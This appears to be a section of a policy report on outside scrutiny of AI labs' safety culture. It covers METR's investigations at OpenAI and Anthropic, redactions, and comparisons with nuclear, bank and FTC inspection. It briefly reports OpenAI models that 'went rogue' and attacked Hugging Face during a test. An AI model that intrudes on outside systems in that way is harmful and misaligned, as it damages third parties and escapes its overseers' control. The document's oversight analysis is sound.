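| Anthropic (2023): no training beyond the reach of its safeguards | 2 | 1 | 1 | Reworded in February 2026 |

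## What outside investigators can see

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it kept its pledge of computing power without seeing how it allocated its chips. Many other questions about safety culture can also be answered only from records that the company holds. An inspector who can read those records has an advantage over anyone running a survey, because staff wrote most of them to get work done, without expecting an outsider to read them. For example, when OpenAI's executives told two worried employees that testing had to go ahead, they were trying to keep a release on schedule.

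Internal records reveal less once people expect an inspection. Staff may phone instead of writing, or copy in a lawyer so that the company can later claim legal privilege. In antitrust cases in 2023 and 2024, US judges criticised Google for letting staff chats be deleted automatically after 24 hours when it had a duty to keep them. An assessor should therefore start with records from before the company announced the inspection, and find out which records the company deletes automatically.

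### Which records to sample

| Record | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Launch-review minutes | Whether people saw the safety results before they fixed the release date | Someone may tidy the minutes afterwards, or managers may have decided earlier in a private chat |
| Overruled objections | Who overruled whom, and whether the reason was a deadline or a flaw in the objection | A company where nobody dares to object has none |
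| Incident tickets | What staff knew when they decided to carry on, and whom they told | A company that monitors its models closely has more tickets |
| Time from report to fix | How quickly safety problems get engineers' attention | Staff can close a ticket without fixing anything |

A ticket for OpenAI's June 27 alert, for example, might show whether the on-call staff knew what another team had seen in May. If they did not know, the failure was mainly poor communication. If they knew and let the test continue, that would be much stronger evidence about priorities.

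The number of overruled objections means little without their content, since even a careful company will overrule weak ones. The assessor could show outside experts a sample of the objections and ask which ones should have stopped the work. To avoid hindsight bias, the assessor would not tell them what happened next.

Average repair times can mislead because they may leave out the slowest repairs, which are still unfinished. Suppose staff reported ten safety problems and fixed six of them, after 2, 4, 6, 9, 12 and 15 days, while four remain open after 90 days. The company could truthfully say that its average completed repair took eight days, but the median for all ten is 13.5 days. Investigators can also compare safety repairs with repairs of faults that cost the company money. If engineers fix a billing error within hours and a hole in a test environment within weeks, the company is probably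 putting revenue first, unless the hole is much harder to fix.

The assessor also has to choose the sample. Suppose a company made 1,000 launch and testing decisions in a year, and managers overrode a serious objection in 50 of them. A random sample of 60 decisions would have about a 96% chance of including at least one override. With only ten overrides, the chance would be about 46%. Neither figure applies if the company picks the 60 decisions.

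Random sampling also fails if the list of decisions is incomplete. To check for this, the assessor can collect objections that people mention in interviews or old messages and see whether they appear in the company's register. If three out of ten are missing, many others probably are too.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let three outside researchers onto its premises to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Two came from METR, and the third was a Redwood Research employee contracted to METR. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they spent six days there over three visits between July 29 and August 16, 2026. The original plan was a single two-day visit.

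The researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions and the test. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for any investigation of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the nature of the test had contributed. OpenAI also set the dates, June 26 to July 13, which it said ran from the first precursor of a particular kind to the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The researchers' remit did not include checking whether that precursor was the first.

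These terms left out most of what an assessor of safety culture would want to know. The warnings in late May came before the period the agreement covered. The alert on June 27 and the outage in early July fell within that period, but the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation and its planned repairs. The researchers therefore had no mandate to find out why the on-call staff had let the test continue, or why the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the earlier warnings.

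The researchers could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR wrote that the return visits led to significant revisions of the report. If the investigation had ended on schedule after two days, the report would have been much less reliable, and readers might not have been able to tell.

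The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, mostly about the incident and how the company had put the data together. They could not test the main model involved, and OpenAI said it had locked its own researchers out of it too.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, but METR could tell readers whether the redactions mattered. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from passages marked in the report. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the models' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response.

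METR took no payment, but the researchers used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models to analyse transcripts that were far too long to read unaided. Perrigo (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that they warned this reliance could weaken the investigation. They did much of the analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a part in the breach. OpenAI also controlled how fast they could use it, and raised the limit tenfold between the first visit and the last. OpenAI was generous with data and computing, but a less willing company could have slowed the work without refusing any request.

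Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that the outside researchers had examined only about a week of events, while OpenAI's own report gave the full account of what came before and after. She also noted that OpenAI's report omitted the specific prompt its staff had given the models, and OpenAI did not respond when she asked about it. The outside researchers had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out and had not checked its claims, so publishing on the same day did not mean they endorsed it.

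METR wrote that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. It still stood by its conclusions and thought the investigation set a strong precedent. Disclosing this incentive makes METR more credible but doesn't remove the incentive, because an evaluator that depends on invitations has to consider how the next company will react.

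### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much more time at Anthropic, where it studied how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It again took no payment but accepted free use of the company's models. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

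METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Readers can check only part of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses at the top of the report. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

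Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Its responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic's reason is plausible for this subject, because a rival could use details of why research is speeding up to speed up its own. It would be much less convincing in a study of safety culture, because the minutes of a meeting where a manager overruled a tester contain little that would help anyone train a better model. If a company redacted most of those minutes, the likelier reasons would be embarrassment, legal risk or the privacy of the people involved, and removing names would protect their privacy.

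METR also compared what Anthropic said publicly with what it wrote privately. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two, as Brinsa reports. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and suggested that describing the result as about two would have been more informative.

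The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but the public wording conveyed more confidence than the company had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models at the time was low, but said that the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An assessor of safety culture could make the same comparison with any safety report by collecting its drafts and finding out who removed which doubts, and why.

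The internal data also provide a check on staff estimates. In informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, Anthropic staff estimated on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Both figures could be right, because people can save hours on their own tasks while the company still waits for a training run to finish. But someone with only the poll might have greatly overestimated the company's progress. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, because of the survey's small sample and the way it framed the questions.

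METR had access to some records that a study of safety culture would need. For example, it learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees. Comparing those dates with the dates of the safety results would show whether the company finished testing its models before its staff began to rely on them. But neither investigation studied safety culture, and the findings should not be used to rank the two companies on it.

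### Inspectors who need no invitation

When Dario Amodei promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators employee-like access, he compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) responded that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. It also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. The point about authority is the strongest, because a bank cannot remove its supervisors, and obstructing a federal bank examination is a crime in the United States.

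American nuclear plants face a similar regime. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission usually keeps two resident inspectors at each operating plant and moves them on after at most seven years so they do not grow too close to the staff. Federal rules give them the same access as regular employees and forbid staff to warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. The inspectors can read the plant's records of problems, attend meetings and watch people work on an ordinary day, so they do not depend on a sample prepared by managers.

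Nuclear operators also inspect one another. After the accident at Three Mile Island, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends a team to each plant for about two weeks, roughly every two years. The teams include staff from other plants, who know what good work looks like and where people cut corners. The institute keeps its grades confidential, which encourages frankness, but chief executives learn how their plants compare, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs. AI companies could copy this, but they compete over research secrets, which nuclear operators seldom do, so OpenAI's engineers would be unwelcome in Anthropic's laboratories.

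Resident inspectors and peer reviews can both miss serious damage. The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had both, yet over several years leaking acid ate a football-sized hole into the lid of its reactor vessel. Workers found it in March 2002, when only a thin steel lining still held back the reactor's pressure. The plant's owner later admitted that employees had misled the regulator about the lid's condition.

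The Dutch central bank comes closest to inspecting culture directly. Since about 2011 it has employed psychologists alongside its financial supervisors to study how the leaders of banks and insurers make decisions. The psychologists read documents, survey and interview staff, and sit in on board meetings, looking for patterns such as a chief executive whom nobody contradicts. The central bank then discusses these patterns with the board and expects the board to deal with them. An observer at an AI company's launch review could look for similar patterns by noting who speaks first, who changes their mind and what happens when a tester disagrees with a vice-president.

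Directors may behave better when a supervisor is present, but the supervisor can compare the meeting with earlier minutes and what people say in private. The central bank keeps its findings about individual firms confidential, so outsiders have little evidence on whether firms with worse assessments later get into more trouble. Supervisors can also become too polite. In 2009 an internal review at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its staff often deferred to the banks they supervised.

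The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) already has compulsory powers over AI companies, though for a different purpose. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. According to CBS News, the FTC reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and had said that people at other AI companies had received such demands.

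The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so it can compare what a company told customers about safety with what its staff were writing at the time. It can ask a court to enforce its demands, and a company that destroys the documents risks prosecution. That gives it better access than METR had at either company, where managers could decline a request. But its lawyers look for violations of the law, and a company can rush its safety tests without deceiving or unfairly harming a consumer. The public may also learn little, because the FTC generally keeps what it collects confidential unless it brings a case.

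Compulsory powers can also be misused. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked an FTC demand for documents from Media Matters, a group that monitors conservative media, after finding that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. A regulator of AI companies would need protection from political pressure for its findings to count as evidence about safety.

### Voluntary access since September 2026

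Anthropic began to carry out Amodei's promise on October 15. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. According to the article's headline, Anthropic cannot veto publication of the risk analysis, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it kept the right to require some redactions. METR can therefore be free to publish a conclusion without being free to publish all the evidence for it. After its earlier assessment of research speed, METR published its verdict without most of the best supporting evidence.

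Sam Altman pledged on September 12 that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access. On November 16 the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge, because OpenAI gives each organisation only the access it thinks that organisation's assessment needs. METR, for instance, will begin with one large training run, though it can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI called this a first phase, so it may widen access later.

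Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential information, including evidence for their conclusions, but it cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

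This rule keeps rumours out of the findings, which is reasonable in a technical assessment, but it would severely limit a study of safety culture. If four engineers separately told an assessor that a manager had pressed them by phone to shorten a test, the assessor could publish this only if OpenAI confirmed it. Staff may also say less to evaluators after the October dismissals.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, extends outside assessment to more of the industry. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are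 due by January 31, 2027.

The dates make it easy to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but the commitments are voluntary, and the auditors are due a month before the standards. Unless the contracts allow for changes, each company could agree a scope that suits it before anyone has defined what an adequate audit includes. An auditor might check only that a safety team exists and meets regularly. To learn whether the team has any influence, the auditor would have to see what happened when the team objected to something.

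### Who pays, who picks the auditor and who can publish

| Arrangement | Who chooses the investigators | Who pays | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI and Anthropic | The company invites METR, which can refuse | METR, apart from free use of the company's models | METR's conclusions, and the evidence the company does not redact |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Each company | Probably each company | Depends on terms not yet public |
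| Resident nuclear inspectors | The regulator | Mostly plant operators, through compulsory fees | Most inspection reports, apart from security matters |
| Nuclear peer review | The industry's institute | Its member companies | Very little |
| Dutch central bank | The central bank | Mostly the firms it supervises, through levies | General lessons, but not findings about a named firm |
| FTC inquiry | The FTC | Mostly the government | Usually little unless the FTC brings a case |

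Industry funding is not necessarily a problem. Nuclear operators pay for their inspectors but cannot choose them, cut their fees or stop them from coming back. The danger is greatest when the company that pays can also replace an auditor who finds too many problems.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) randomly moved some factories to a system in which auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and faced spot checks of their readings. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories polluted less.

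The researchers changed several things at once, so the result does not show how much the random assignment alone mattered. Smoke is also easier to spot-check than culture, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney. At an AI company, a second team could read a sample of the same tickets and minutes and see whether it reached the same judgements.

Facebook's privacy audits show that a legal order is not enough if the company still hires the auditor. A 2012 settlement with the FTC required Facebook to have its privacy programme assessed every two years. PwC, the accounting firm Facebook paid to do this, found the company's controls effective for February 2015 to February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained data about its users.

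METR avoids some of these pressures by refusing fees, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. But Anthropic still decides whom to invite. It has also chosen SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is talking to Hugging Face. An evaluator can also depend on a company for access it needs for its research, or for the prospect of future work. Mowshowitz thinks that Goodfire's assessment at OpenAI looks much like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

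A body separate from management could make the choice instead. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and help choose its board. The trust could have requested an outside review of the August risk report but had not done so when the report came out, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR reviewed part of the report anyway, under its own agreement with the company.

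Publication raises a different problem, because companies have legitimate reasons to keep some information secret and outsiders cannot tell which information that is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts Anthropic's redactions as a condition of getting METR's report at all, but endorses a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the company for the redacted material. Legislators could then read it in private and say whether the redactions were justified, without revealing the details to rivals. A court or regulator could do the same.

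For a study of safety culture, the contract could settle most of this in advance. The company would list the few kinds of information it may remove, such as training methods, security details and people's names, and an independent referee would rule on disputes. The assessors would publish how many requests the company refused and what each request was for. A company that let them read 60 launch decisions but refused all ten that involved an overruled objection could then no longer claim to have given nearly complete access.
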